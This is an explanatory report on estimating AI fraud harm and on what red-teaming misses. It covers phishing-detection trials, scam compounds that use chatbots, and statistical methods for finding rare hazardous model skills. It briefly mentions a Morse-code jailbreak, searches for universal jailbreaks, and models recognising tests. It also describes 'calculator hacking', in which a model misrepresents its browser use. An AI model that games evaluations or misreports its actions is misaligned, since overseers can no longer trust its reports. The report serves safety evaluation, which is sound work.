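| Written by experts | 9 | 100% | 55% |
| Legitimate | 18 | 0% | 11% |

Claude caught 97.25% of the phishing emails, and all ten it missed were ordinary ones. GPT-4o missed most of the AI-written emails and flagged two of the 18 legitimate ones. The two models came from the same generation and saw the same text, so one model's success is weak evidence that another will succeed.

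Claude's score is less reliable than it looks. The 301 AI-written emails all came from one tool with one set of instructions, so they probably resembled each other. Claude also often cited the sender's address as its reason for suspicion, and that clue would be missing if criminals sent the email from a genuine account they had taken over.

The finding of no false alarms comes from only 18 legitimate emails, so the true rate could be as high as about 15%. The test set was 95% phishing, whereas most real email is legitimate. When phishing is rare, even a low false-alarm rate makes most warnings wrong, as it does in a search for people with a rare attribute. People soon ignore such a filter. Heiding and colleagues say future work should test detection on a balanced set of emails.

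The wording of the question also affects the result. In a smaller test, with 20 emails and five models, the researchers first asked what each email was meant to achieve, and then whether anything about it was suspicious. The models caught more phishing when asked the second question. Claude did so without false alarms, but Mistral then flagged many legitimate emails.

Checking 1,000 emails costs between $3 and $9, and Heiding and colleagues estimate that most models would save more money than they cost to run. The models were from 2024, and newer ones are probably better at both writing and detecting such emails. Attackers can use the same models as defenders. Heiding and Lermen warn that criminals can rewrite a message until the detector accepts it, and that no detector can rely on wording alone, because a fraudulent message and an honest one may be worded identically. They would rather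 have mail systems prove who sent a message.

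## Judging what measured fraud skills mean for real fraud

To estimate harm from a trial's click rate, an analyst has to trace the crime from the click to its end and find the stage that limits how much criminals can steal.

Most frauds have five stages: finding targets, contacting them, persuading them, collecting the money, and laundering it so that nobody can trace it to the crime. Suppose a gang can persuade 100 victims a month, but banks close its accounts so quickly that it can collect from only 40. A model that let the gang persuade 200 would not increase its takings, though the gang could manage with fewer writers. If a gang had plenty of accounts but too few writers, the same model could double its takings. A test of the model's writing would produce the same score in both cases.

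### Who does the work in a scam compound

The best evidence on how fraudsters divide their work comes from romance-baiting, in which a scammer befriends someone online for weeks and then steers them into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, mostly low-level workers whom traffickers had forced into the job. In one division in Myanmar, 87% of the roughly 300 staff contacted victims and built their trust. The other 13% took the money, laundered it, ran the technology and managed everyone else. Once workers had won a victim's trust, they had to hand the victim to senior staff, because a mistake at that point could waste weeks of work.

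The stage with the most workers, conversation, is not necessarily the one that limits the crime, even though it looks like the obvious one to automate. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers used it to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. Nobody described a compound that had automated the whole scam. Insiders said the main barrier was cost, since trafficked labor was still cheaper than running the conversations through an AI developer's paid interface.

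Gressel and colleagues also tested persuasion over a week, which the email trials did not. Each of 22 volunteers chatted on WhatsApp with two partners, without knowing that one was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent succeeded with 46% of them (about ten people) and the human partners with 18% (about four). The human partners had only six hours of training, and the two sides recommended different apps, so the trial doesn't show that models beat experienced scammers. It does suggest that a model can do the work that occupies most of a scam compound's staff. The volunteers had agreed to talk to strangers for a week, so the trial did not test finding people who will reply.

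### Documented cases

AI developers publish threat reports on misuse they have found and stopped. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an app studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. During two weeks in April 2026, over 4,700 AI personas chatted with at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes Date Bait, a scam probably run from Cambodia that offered Indonesian men a fake dating service and then charged them for a series of "tasks". The table compares these two operations with the compounds.

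| Stage | Compounds (Gressel and colleagues) | Date Bait (OpenAI) | Dating apps (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Workers send mass messages and use fake profiles | Paid social media ads aimed at interests such as golf and yachts | Users join one of the apps |
| Contact | Workers, with ChatGPT polishing their messages | A chatbot posing as a receptionist | AI personas, with about one real person for every three |
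| Persuasion | Workers, with ChatGPT drafting replies | Human "mentors" using ChatGPT | AI personas, with real people for video calls |
| Collecting money | Senior staff | Staff request bank transfers and digital payments | Users buy coins in the app to keep chatting |
| Laundering | Senior staff | Not reported | Not reported |

All three operations used models mainly to contact and persuade people. The dating apps went furthest in replacing human workers, perhaps because each user paid in small amounts through the app and nobody had to talk a victim into a large transfer. The studio still hired real people for the video calls that made the apps look genuine. Anthropic warns that the cases it publishes are not typical misuse, and it gives no figure for the studio's income.

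OpenAI judged that AI-written content was not decisive in the operations it studied, and that targeted ads seemed to be a key driver of the Date Bait scam. It estimated that the scammers may have dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and taken thousands of dollars a day. These figures come from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not check them.

OpenAI describes a similar case in *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), where another Cambodian network used ChatGPT for translation, fake profiles, forged documents and records of its workers' debts. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI found that scammers were adding AI to their existing methods rather than building new ones around it. The dating apps are a counterexample, because their operator could not have held so many conversations without a model.

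Criminals also use models for tasks other than contacting and persuading victims. Anthropic (2025) describes cases of profiling victims from stolen data, running a store for stolen cards and creating synthetic identities. A convincing false identity could help a fraudster open a bank account, so a model's skill at forgery may matter more than its skill at writing where criminals struggle to collect money.

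### What criminals discuss on forums

Threat reports cover only the criminals a developer has caught. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) took a wider view in *All the Pieces Matter!*, searching 373,024 posts and comments from nine fraud and hacking communities on Dread, a dark web forum, for mentions of AI. Only 1,102 (0.30%) mentioned it, and 62% of those were in the hacking community. The community about exploiting banks had three mentions and the one about laundering had five. At the average rate for all nine communities, these two would have had about 52 in total. Laundering posts drew more replies than any others, so criminals evidently have many questions about laundering but seldom mention AI when they discuss it.

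People may mention a method without using it, and a gang with a working method has little reason to advertise it. Also, Dread is an English-language forum, while many of the groups behind the largest scams trade in Chinese on Telegram.

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, read about 3,200 threads selected from 97,895 on cybercrime forums between November 2022 and December 2025, and reached a similar result. Criminals used AI mainly for work that was already heavily automated, such as search-engine spam, social media bots and some romance scams. Hughes and colleagues argue that a key barrier to growth is the boring work of administration, customer management and cashing out. They also found that developers' safeguards hold criminals back. But safeguards seem weaker against scams that consist of friendly conversation. The safety filters that Gressel and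 colleagues tested flagged none of the romance-baiting dialogues, and Anthropic found that its model stayed in character in nearly all the dating-app exchanges it sampled.

Hughes and colleagues deliberately excluded organized crime groups, such as those that run the scam compounds. Their finding of little disruption therefore applies to small operators and is much weaker evidence about the groups behind the costliest romance and investment scams.

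### Estimates of AI's share

The FBI's figure of $893 million is the closest thing to an official estimate of AI's share of fraud losses. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that it comes from 22,364 complaints in 2025 that referred to AI. These made up 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of losses, with an average loss of about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the $893 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

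This method can undercount or overcount losses. It misses victims who did not recognize that AI was used, but it counts the whole loss even when a model may only have corrected a scammer's grammar, and it could include people who bought a fake AI trading product from an ordinary human fraudster. Even a perfect count would measure how much money criminals took while using AI, not how much less they would have taken without it.

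In an analysis reprinted by Asia Times, Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, identified scams whose digital wallets had paid Chinese sellers of AI tools such as face-swapping software. These scams took $3.2 million each on average, compared with $719,000 for the others. This 4.5-fold difference is not a measure of AI's effect, because large operations buy more tools of every kind. By the same comparison, scams that use phishing kits are 688 times more effective in dollar terms, even though some of those kits probably cost under $500. The comparison group also includes any scam that paid for ChatGPT with a card, so it is not free of AI use.

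Security companies' counts of "AI-generated" phishing emails are weaker evidence still. A company can observe that an email is fraudulent, but it usually has to guess whether a model wrote it. Suppose fraudsters used models for 10,000 of 100,000 phishing emails, and a detector catches 70% of these but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It reports

7,000 + 9,000 = 16,000

More than half of the emails the company reports as AI-written were actually written by people. It would still report 10,000 if no fraudster had used a model. The company can't easily correct for this, because criminals don't label their AI-written emails. Hughes and colleagues add that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend and seldom release their data. A count of emails also doesn't measure losses, since a fraudster may use a model to rewrite a message that would have gone out anyway.

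An estimate of net harm would also have to subtract the fraud that models prevent. OpenAI says people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as criminals use it to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. But a scammer may reach hundreds of people in one session, many more than the few, at most, whom a user protects by asking about a possible scam.

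### The case that better text changes little

Criminals already steal a great deal with standard messages. According to a Google lawsuit that Chainalysis cites, a group that sent fake text messages about unpaid road tolls made $1 billion in three years from over a million victims. The group used a kit with hundreds of ready-made website templates. Better writing might have raised its success rate, but the group didn't need it to steal on a large scale.

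Fraud gangs that use forced labor already pay little for it, so an AI model saves them little money. They still have to move what they steal through accounts that banks and police can freeze, and models have played little visible part in that laundering. If laundering limits how much a gang can make, deceiving more victims will only leave it with more money it cannot move.

That limit may be rising without AI, though. Chainalysis estimates that criminals laundered over $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of it, having grown from a handful of active wallets a few years earlier to nearly 1,800. The total covers all kinds of crime, not only fraud, but this growth suggests that laundering capacity isn't fixed.

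### The case that cheap personalization creates new targets

The opposing argument concerns people whom criminals currently leave alone because they are not worth the effort. Take an invented fraud in which 1% of attempts succeed and each success brings in $300. The average gain per attempt is

0.01 × $300 = $3

so an attempt pays only if it costs less than $3. At $20 an hour, that buys nine minutes of work. In the trial by Heiding and colleagues, researching a person and writing to them by hand took almost 34 minutes, which would cost about $11 and lose money on nearly every attempt. The automated version cost about four cents. At that price, the fraud would still pay if only one attempt in 7,000 succeeded, or if each success brought in just $5.

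Gressel and colleagues found that scammers drop targets who have little money, reply rarely or remain doubtful. Scammers would have no reason to drop these targets if a model could chat with them for almost nothing.

The example leaves out the later stages. If collecting and laundering each payment costs $100, the fraudster keeps $200, and an attempt must cost less than $2 to be profitable. If it costs $300, no attempt is profitable, even if messages are free. Once messages are nearly free, the cost of collecting a payment determines how poor a target can be and still be worth attacking. A criminal who takes small sums through an app store can profitably target much poorer people than one who needs a new bank account for every few victims.

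The result also depends heavily on wages. If a compound pays its workers the equivalent of $2 an hour, 34 minutes of work costs about $1.13, so the fraud in this invented example is already profitable without a model. Cheap personalization would therefore make the most difference to fraudsters without forced labor, such as someone working alone in a rich country. Success rates could also fall as more criminals write to the same people, though in this example they could fall a long way before the automated version became unprofitable.

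The two positions are partly compatible, because labor and laundering can limit large investment scams while cheap messages open up smaller frauds with an easy way to collect payment. On present evidence, the claim about labor and laundering better describes what criminals have done so far. The claim about new targets is mostly a prediction, and the dating apps are the closest thing to an example of it.

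### Data that would decide the matter

If cheap personalization is bringing in new targets, the number of people who lose small sums should rise quickly. Chainalysis reports that the average cryptocurrency scam payment rose from $782 in 2024 to $2,764 in 2025, which suggests otherwise, but a few large scams can raise the average, and people who lose $50 rarely file a complaint. Annual surveys that ask a random sample the same questions about small losses would be a better test.

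Laundering fees would help test the view that laundering capacity limits fraud. If it does, launderers should be able to charge a larger share of each payment when scammers bring them more money. If fraud losses climb while fees stay flat or fall, something else is probably the limit.

Police could learn more from the records they seize in compound raids. The most useful figures would be the number of conversations each worker handled, the number of victims and the amount stolen, before and after the gang adopted a model. A gang that cut its staff but stole the same amount would have used AI to save money, while one that kept its staff and stole twice as much would have caused more harm.

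Developers could also use their own bans as an experiment. After they shut down a network's accounts, blockchain analysts could check whether payments into its wallets fell compared with payments to similar networks still operating. The dating-app studio used models from several developers, so a ban by one company might only push a gang to use another company's models. The test would work best if several companies banned the same network on the same day.

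## Estimating what testers miss and users find

Researchers could measure attribute inference and phishing because somebody had already thought of them as dangers. A developer also needs some idea of how many hazardous skills its testers missed. Users try a much wider range of uses after a release than testers try before it, and this difference is called the exploration gap. Nobody can list what is in the gap, but simple probability gives a rough idea of its size.

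### The chance of missing a rare skill

Suppose that a hazardous skill shows in a fraction p of varied sessions, where a session is one conversation or one task. The chance that a single session doesn't show it is 1 − p. If the sessions are independent, the chance that n of them all fail to show it is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

The approximation is very close when p is small. For a skill that appears in 1 of every 100,000 sessions, 20,000 test sessions give an np of 0.2, and e^(−0.2) is about 0.82, so testers have about an 82% chance of never seeing the skill. If users then hold 100 million sessions a day, it will appear about 1,000 times a day.

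In practice, testers know the number of sessions they ran, n, but not the skill's rate, p. If no session showed the skill, they can still estimate an upper limit on p by setting e^(−np), the chance of seeing nothing, equal to 0.05. This gives an np of about 3, so the limit is about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the skill never appears in 20,000 test sessions, it could still appear in as many as 1 in 6,700 sessions, or 15,000 times a day across 100 million daily sessions. Testers would need 300,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing a skill with a rate of 1 in 100,000.

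| How often the skill shows | Chance of finding it in 2,000 sessions | In 20,000 sessions | In 1 million sessions | Daily appearances in 100 million user sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 86% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 18% | 86% | Over 99.9% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2% | 18% | Over 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.2% | 2% | 63% | 100 |

These figures assume that test sessions are as varied as users' sessions. If testers run the same 200 prompts 100 times each, they have 20,000 sessions but hardly more variety than 200 sessions would give them. Applying the rule of three to all 20,000 would then make them far too confident.

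### Test teams and user numbers

Developers publish little about the size of their test teams. In 2024, OpenAI asked 65 red teamers to explore what the final versions of GPT-4o could do and to test their safeguards. If each held 50 sessions a day, the team would need just over six days to reach 20,000 sessions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra mentions testing by people inside and outside the company but gives no number of testers.

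Trajectory Labs, the firm that attacked the safeguards of Claude Fable 5.1, made its 6,500 requests at about 88 an hour. At that rate, 20,000 requests would take about 230 hours.

The number of users is much easier to find. ChatGPT users were sending more than 3 billion messages a day in August 2025, according to Newsio's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025). At ten messages per session, that is 300 million sessions a day, so the 100 million in the example is a modest assumption. OpenAI has since grown to 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

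Automation allows much more testing, but developers tend to aim it at a specific target. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get past a model's safeguards on many different requests. The search tested safeguards that OpenAI had designed around its threat models for cyberattacks and biology, so it would not necessarily find a new hazardous skill that no safeguard covers.

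### What a fixed list gains and leaves out

A list of domains makes testing far more efficient. Suppose a hazardous biology skill appears in 1 of every 100,000 ordinary sessions, but in 1 of every 100 sessions where a tester asks about the right part of biology. The tester then needs about 300 sessions, instead of 300,000, for a 95% chance of seeing it.

Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety research, invited proposals for new tests until April 2025, with typical grants of $200,000 to $5 million. It listed the abilities it most wanted to measure, such as AI research, cyberattack and undermining human oversight. It would consider a test of any other ability only if a threat model showed that the ability was necessary for a global catastrophe. It also preferred tests of specific dangerous skills to tests of general ones, because a high score on a specific test is better evidence of danger.

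The same focus leaves other skills almost untested. A session about growing viruses will almost never show that a model can find a stranger's home address. In biology sessions, p for that skill is close to zero, so np stays close to zero even if testers add many more of them.

Developers could respond by letting testers spend some of their time on whatever they like. If a team with 20,000 sessions moves 2,000 of them to free exploration, its chance of seeing a particular off-list skill that appears in 1 in 100,000 sessions rises from about zero to 2%. Even if the team explored freely in all 20,000 sessions, the chance would be only 18%.

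Free exploration looks better when there are many such skills. If a model has 50 of them, each with a rate of 1 in 100,000, the 2,000 sessions will find one on average. Setting those sessions aside also takes little away from testing the listed domains. A team that spreads 20,000 sessions over four domains has 5,000 for each, and reducing that to 4,500 still leaves far more than the 300 needed. So a developer has little reason not to set aside a tenth of its sessions, but it shouldn't expect them to find most of these skills. Automated search can run hundreds of thousands of varied sessions, but people have to check its false alarms.

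More varied testers would help too, since a teacher or a bailiff may try things that a security researcher would not think of. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a proposal for public red teaming, describes the main aim of red teaming as seeing a system's entire "harm surface". It also reports that few organizations have tried to run large public exercises, despite broad support for the idea.

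### Expert testers and users who report nothing

The calculations so far treat a tester like a randomly chosen user, which underestimates what testers find. Suppose an expert's sessions are ten times as likely as an ordinary user's to show a skill. For the skill with a rate of 1 in 100,000, the expected number of sessions that show it among 20,000 expert sessions (np) is then 2, and the chance of missing it falls from 82% to 14%. If an expert's sessions are 100 times as likely to show it, the team will almost certainly see it.

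A small group of people can find problems that nobody told them to look for. For example, OpenAI's outside testers noticed that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the voice of the person speaking to it, which OpenAI counts as a newly discovered risk.

Experts have this advantage only when their knowledge leads them to look in the right place. A virologist is probably no better than an average user at noticing that a model can profile tenants for a landlord, and may be worse if assigned to ask about viruses. The *Singapore Consensus* mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions when users asked in Morse code, a flaw people discovered only after its release. This was a failure of the safeguards and not a new skill, but it shows how a team of specialists can miss an unusual way of asking.

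The calculations also overestimate how much users will reveal, because a skill that appears 1,000 times a day may produce very few reports. Most people who get a useful answer have no reason to consider it hazardous. The person at risk is often someone else, who never sees the conversation, and a user with bad intentions will keep quiet about a method that works.

If one user in 100 recognizes the danger and one in 100 of those tells the developer or the public, the 1,000 daily appearances lead to one report every ten days on average. After 30 days and about 30,000 appearances, the expected number of reports is three, so by the rule of three there is a 95% chance that at least one person has reported the skill. Both fractions are invented, and real ones probably vary a great deal between skills. Still, the example shows that it can take a long time for anyone to report a skill that many people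 have already used. Estimating how long discovery takes in practice would require records of real cases.

### Estimating the number of undiscovered skills

The miss probability applies to one skill with a known rate, so a developer can't use it to estimate how many skills its testers have missed. Ecologists have a similar problem with animals they can't count one by one, and they use a method called capture and recapture to solve it. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later catch a second group. If most of the second group are already marked, the first catch probably included most of the population.

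Two testing teams can use the same method. Suppose that one team finds 20 hazardous skills and another, working separately, finds 15, with 6 on both lists. The second team has found 6 of the first team's 20 skills, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all the skills that the model has, its 15 skills are 30% of the total:

20 × 15 / 6 = 50

Together, the teams have found 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different skills, so about 21 remain undiscovered.

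The estimate is quite uncertain because it depends on a small overlap. If the teams had found 4 skills in common, the estimated total would be 75, and with 8 it would be about 38. A standard formula for small samples gives 47 for the original figures, with a 95% range from below 29, the number already found, to about 67.

The method assumes independence, meaning that a skill on the first team's list is no more likely than any other to be on the second team's. This assumption fails if the teams share training, tools or a list of domains, because they will then find the same things. The overlap becomes too large and the estimate too low.

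It also fails if some skills are much easier to find than others. Suppose a model has 100 hazardous skills, 30 of them easy to find. Each team has a 50% chance of finding each easy skill and no chance of finding the other 70. The teams will find about 15 each, with seven or eight in common, and will estimate a total of about 30. They will believe they have found three-quarters of the skills between them, when they have found less than a quarter.

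Teams that divide the work make the opposite mistake. If one takes fraud and the other surveillance, they may find only two of the same skills, and the same formula gives an estimate of 150.

A developer can easily avoid overestimates of this kind by telling both teams to explore everything, but underestimates are harder to avoid. According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the companies that develop the leading systems do most of the red teaming themselves, and red teams do not always represent the public. Two teams from one company will probably share many habits, so their estimate is more likely to be a minimum than a best guess. A developer could get a better estimate by recruiting teams with very different backgrounds and keeping them from seeing each other's notes.

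The teams must also test the same version of the model with the same tools, because internet access or better prompts can add skills between the first count and the second. And they have to agree on what counts as one skill. If one team records "finds home addresses" and the other records "works out where a photograph was taken", someone has to decide whether these are the same skill. With an overlap of 6, each such decision changes the estimated total by about seven to ten skills.

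### Replaying users' conversations before release

Developers with many users can test a new model on the variety of requests those users make. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a user message. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. Software searches these replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior and estimates how often the known kinds occur. After the release, the researchers repeat the measurement on real conversations to check how accurate the estimates were.

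The researchers analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Models can often recognize ordinary tests, and another advantage of the method is that its simulated conversations are harder to recognize. GPT-5.2, when asked whether each conversation was a test, classified at least 98.9% of every type of ordinary test as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rates for simulated conversations were much closer to the rate for real ones.

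Williams and colleagues compared the simulation's forecasts with those from OpenAI's older tests, which reuse prompts that had caused problems before. When a type of misbehavior became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, and the older tests did so in 7. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better on average than assuming every rate would stay the same as in the previous model.

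The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live product, which they expect to be able to reduce.

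Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that the method can find a new behavior. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers' search later found it in a simulation of that release. This is a single success, though, and the behavior was fairly common.

For rarer behavior, Williams and colleagues calculated what their sample could rule out. With about 700,000 conversations, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 1 in 233,000 on a behavior's rate. But they assumed that their search would notice a new type of misbehavior only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new types at once. These assumptions raised the limit to 0.00286%, or about 1 in 35,000. A behavior just below that rate would still appear almost 2,900 times a day in 100 million sessions. They note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably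 not appear in a simulation of 1 million. By the miss formula, the chance of missing it is about 90%.

The sample also excludes business accounts, conversations with attached files and requests that software sends directly to the model. An operation that automates fraud would probably send its requests through software. The search looks for misbehavior by the model, so it may miss a correct, polite answer that helps somebody trace a former partner.

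Another weakness of old conversations is that they contain only what people thought to ask an earlier model. If the new model is the first that can do something, few users will have asked for it. Williams and colleagues accept that better sampling would still miss risks from new abilities that old conversations don't bring out.

Outside researchers could use this method with public data to estimate roughly how common a behavior will be, without seeing any company's records. When Williams and colleagues ran it on 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own recent data.

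### Forecasting rare behavior from a small test

Extrapolation is a way to estimate the risk of events too rare to appear in a test. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied it to language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

A model may refuse a harmful request 999 times and answer it once, so an ordinary test that asks once will usually record a refusal. Jones and colleagues instead estimate each request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer contains the harmful behavior. This estimate is informative even if the test never produces a harmful answer.

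The method has four steps:

1. Testers collect a few hundred requests aimed at one behavior and estimate the elicitation probability q of each.
2. They convert each probability into a score, s = −log(−log q), which rises as q rises.
3. They take the ten highest scores and plot each one against the logarithm of the share of requests that score higher. The points tend to lie close to a straight line.
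4. They extend the line to the share 1/n, which gives a forecast of the highest score among n requests, and convert that score back into a probability.

The line in step 3 has the form

log(share of requests scoring above s) ≈ a·s + b

where a is negative. Setting the share to 1/n gives s = −(log n + b)/a.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safeguards wrote 100,000 requests for each set of instructions. The researchers measured the risk in samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and used it to forecast the risk of the riskiest request among 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000.

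A forecast that is too low is worse than one that is too high, because it gives a developer false confidence. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a standard curve to all the scores. The method's average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must have been much further off. Many of these larger errors were in forecasts of tiny probabilities, where a large factor makes little practical difference.

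The researchers also forecast the chance of getting at least one harmful answer from up to 500,000 requests, with one reply to each. This chance can be high even if no single request is likely to produce a harmful answer, so an attacker who can keep asking does not need a reliable method. For example, a million requests that each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer will produce at least one about 63% of the time.

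Jones and colleagues tested at most a thousandfold increase in scale, and they drew the small and large samples of requests from the same source. Going from 1,000 test requests to 100 million daily sessions is a hundred-thousandfold increase, and real users change what they ask as they learn what works.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found that the method can fail on more natural data. They took real user messages marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

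They trace part of the problem to rare kinds of input. Suppose one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while 10 billion prompts in real use will contain about 100. If these prompts work differently from the others, the scores on common prompts won't reveal them, and extrapolating from those scores won't give the right estimate.

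Schwarzer and Niekum propose making the forecast more accurate by training the model on the forecast's errors, with a rule that discourages the model from becoming riskier. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than six for training that only lowered the risk. The method also improved forecasts on the toxic messages. A developer would still have to choose in advance which failure to train on.

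Another approach makes rare failures more common during testing. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this for a given request by altering a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that produces harmful answers more often. The researchers collect answers from this version and give each one a weight that reflects how likely the original model would have been to write it. The weighted average estimates the original model's failure rate with far fewer samples than testing the original model directly would require.

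*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies rare-event methods to another narrow failure, in which a model uses excessive computing power. Its method triggered severe cases in ten models that anyone can download and two leading commercial ones, and estimated how often such cases would occur.

All of these forecasts need a way to score the failure, so they can't be used for a skill that nobody has described. A developer could use them now to estimate how often its model will give a stalker somebody's address, because a grader can recognize that answer.

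## Searching for hazardous skills without a fixed list

Open-ended testing could reveal a skill that forecasts of known failures can't, because testers don't decide in advance which harmful ability to look for. People can explore a model freely, or software can generate thousands of tasks and record which ones the model solves. Both approaches have turned up surprises, but so far the best-documented ones are mostly odd behavior, loopholes in tests and unusual puzzles, not hazardous skills.

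### Exploration by people

Companies that sign the EU Code of Practice agree to do some open-ended testing. Measure 3.2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code on the most severe risks, requires them to look for unexpected behavior and the limits of a model's abilities. This testing is meant to help a developer understand a risk it has already identified. The developer first lists its model's systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to things such as public safety or fundamental rights, and then evaluates the model for each one. A team assigned to cyberattack would therefore do its open-ended testing on that risk. It might notice that the model is good at tracing people, but looking for that skill would not be part of its assignment.

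Such a discovery could still become a listed risk in the next round of testing, because developers have to consider what they know about a model each time they identify its risks. Mass exposure of private facts might qualify as a harm to fundamental rights, though OpenAI's definition of severe harm doesn't mention those rights.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template that developers can adapt to follow the Code. It covers evaluators' qualifications, computing resources and elicitation methods in detail, but mentions open-ended testing in only one line of its summary. A developer using it would still have to decide who does this testing, for how long, and what to do with any discoveries. METR says the template does not necessarily represent its ideal framework. METR removed red teaming from the template when it updated the text to match the final Code.

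The template also allows lighter testing for a model that scores no higher on simple benchmarks than an older one with a good safety record, provided it raises no materially different risk scenarios. A developer can check for different risks only against scenarios somebody has imagined, so a model with an unexpected skill could qualify for less testing. The developer must keep watching for unexpected abilities whether or not the model qualifies.

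Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, propose something closer to a real search. Most of them work at SaferAI, which found developers' frameworks very weak on identifying new domains of risk. They want staff and outside testers to explore without predefined categories, using a systematic method and with enough time, expertise and access. Developers would promise not to suppress what outsiders find. Each discovery would go through several stages of review, ending in a full threat model if it is serious. Early on, reviewers could draw a fishbone diagram, which groups the possible causes of an event.

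Their example of an unforeseen factor is long context, the ability to read a lot of text at once. A threat model for biological weapons might assume that a model's dangerous knowledge comes from its training. But a model without that knowledge could still help if it can read a stack of papers supplied by the user. Long context is therefore a new path to a harm that is already listed.

Campos and colleagues recommend that developers write their threat models and set their thresholds before the final training run. Open-ended red teaming would then be one of only two kinds of risk assessment left to do before release. This saves time, but it means the search happens when the pressure to launch is greatest and a surprising result is most inconvenient. Testers could reduce this problem by also exploring earlier versions of the model.

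Unscripted testing can work quickly when the testers have a realistic setting. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, 2026) describes a test in which six AI agents on a live chat server had email accounts, lasting memory and full control of a computer's command line. Twenty researchers interacted with them for two weeks, some making ordinary requests and others looking for weaknesses, and found ten vulnerabilities in at most 280 person-days of work. But these were weaknesses in the agents, and searching for skills that could hurt other people might be slower.

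Developers describe their evaluations to the EU's AI Office in a report on each model, but the public may see only a summary. Outsiders therefore know about open-ended testing mainly from what companies choose to publish, and by 2026 much of that concerned how models behave rather than what they can do. Anthropic has used an automated tool called Petri to examine every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI replays old conversations to look for new kinds of misbehavior. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes some work by outside laboratories as open-ended, but that work was limited to key risk areas such as autonomy and cyberattack.

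### A model that invents the tasks

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, automated the search for abilities. They gave one model the role of scientist, which invents tasks, and another the role of subject, which attempts them. The process repeats four steps:

1. The scientist reads a random sample from an archive of earlier tasks. The archive starts with trivial ones, such as repeating a greeting.
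2. It writes a new family of tasks as a computer program, with instructions for the subject and a way to score the answers. If no program can check an answer, GPT-4o judges it. The scientist also checks how easily the subject solves the tasks and adjusts their difficulty.
3. Software finds the most similar tasks in the archive, and the scientist discards the new family if it is not interestingly different from them.
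4. The subject attempts what remains. The archive records tasks that it consistently solves as abilities and tasks that it consistently fails as failures.

Lu and colleagues first used GPT-4o in both roles. After 5,000 rounds, the archive held 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, including puzzles, programming, legal questions and creative writing. The tasks cost about ten cents each. GPT-4o solved a new logic riddle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row.

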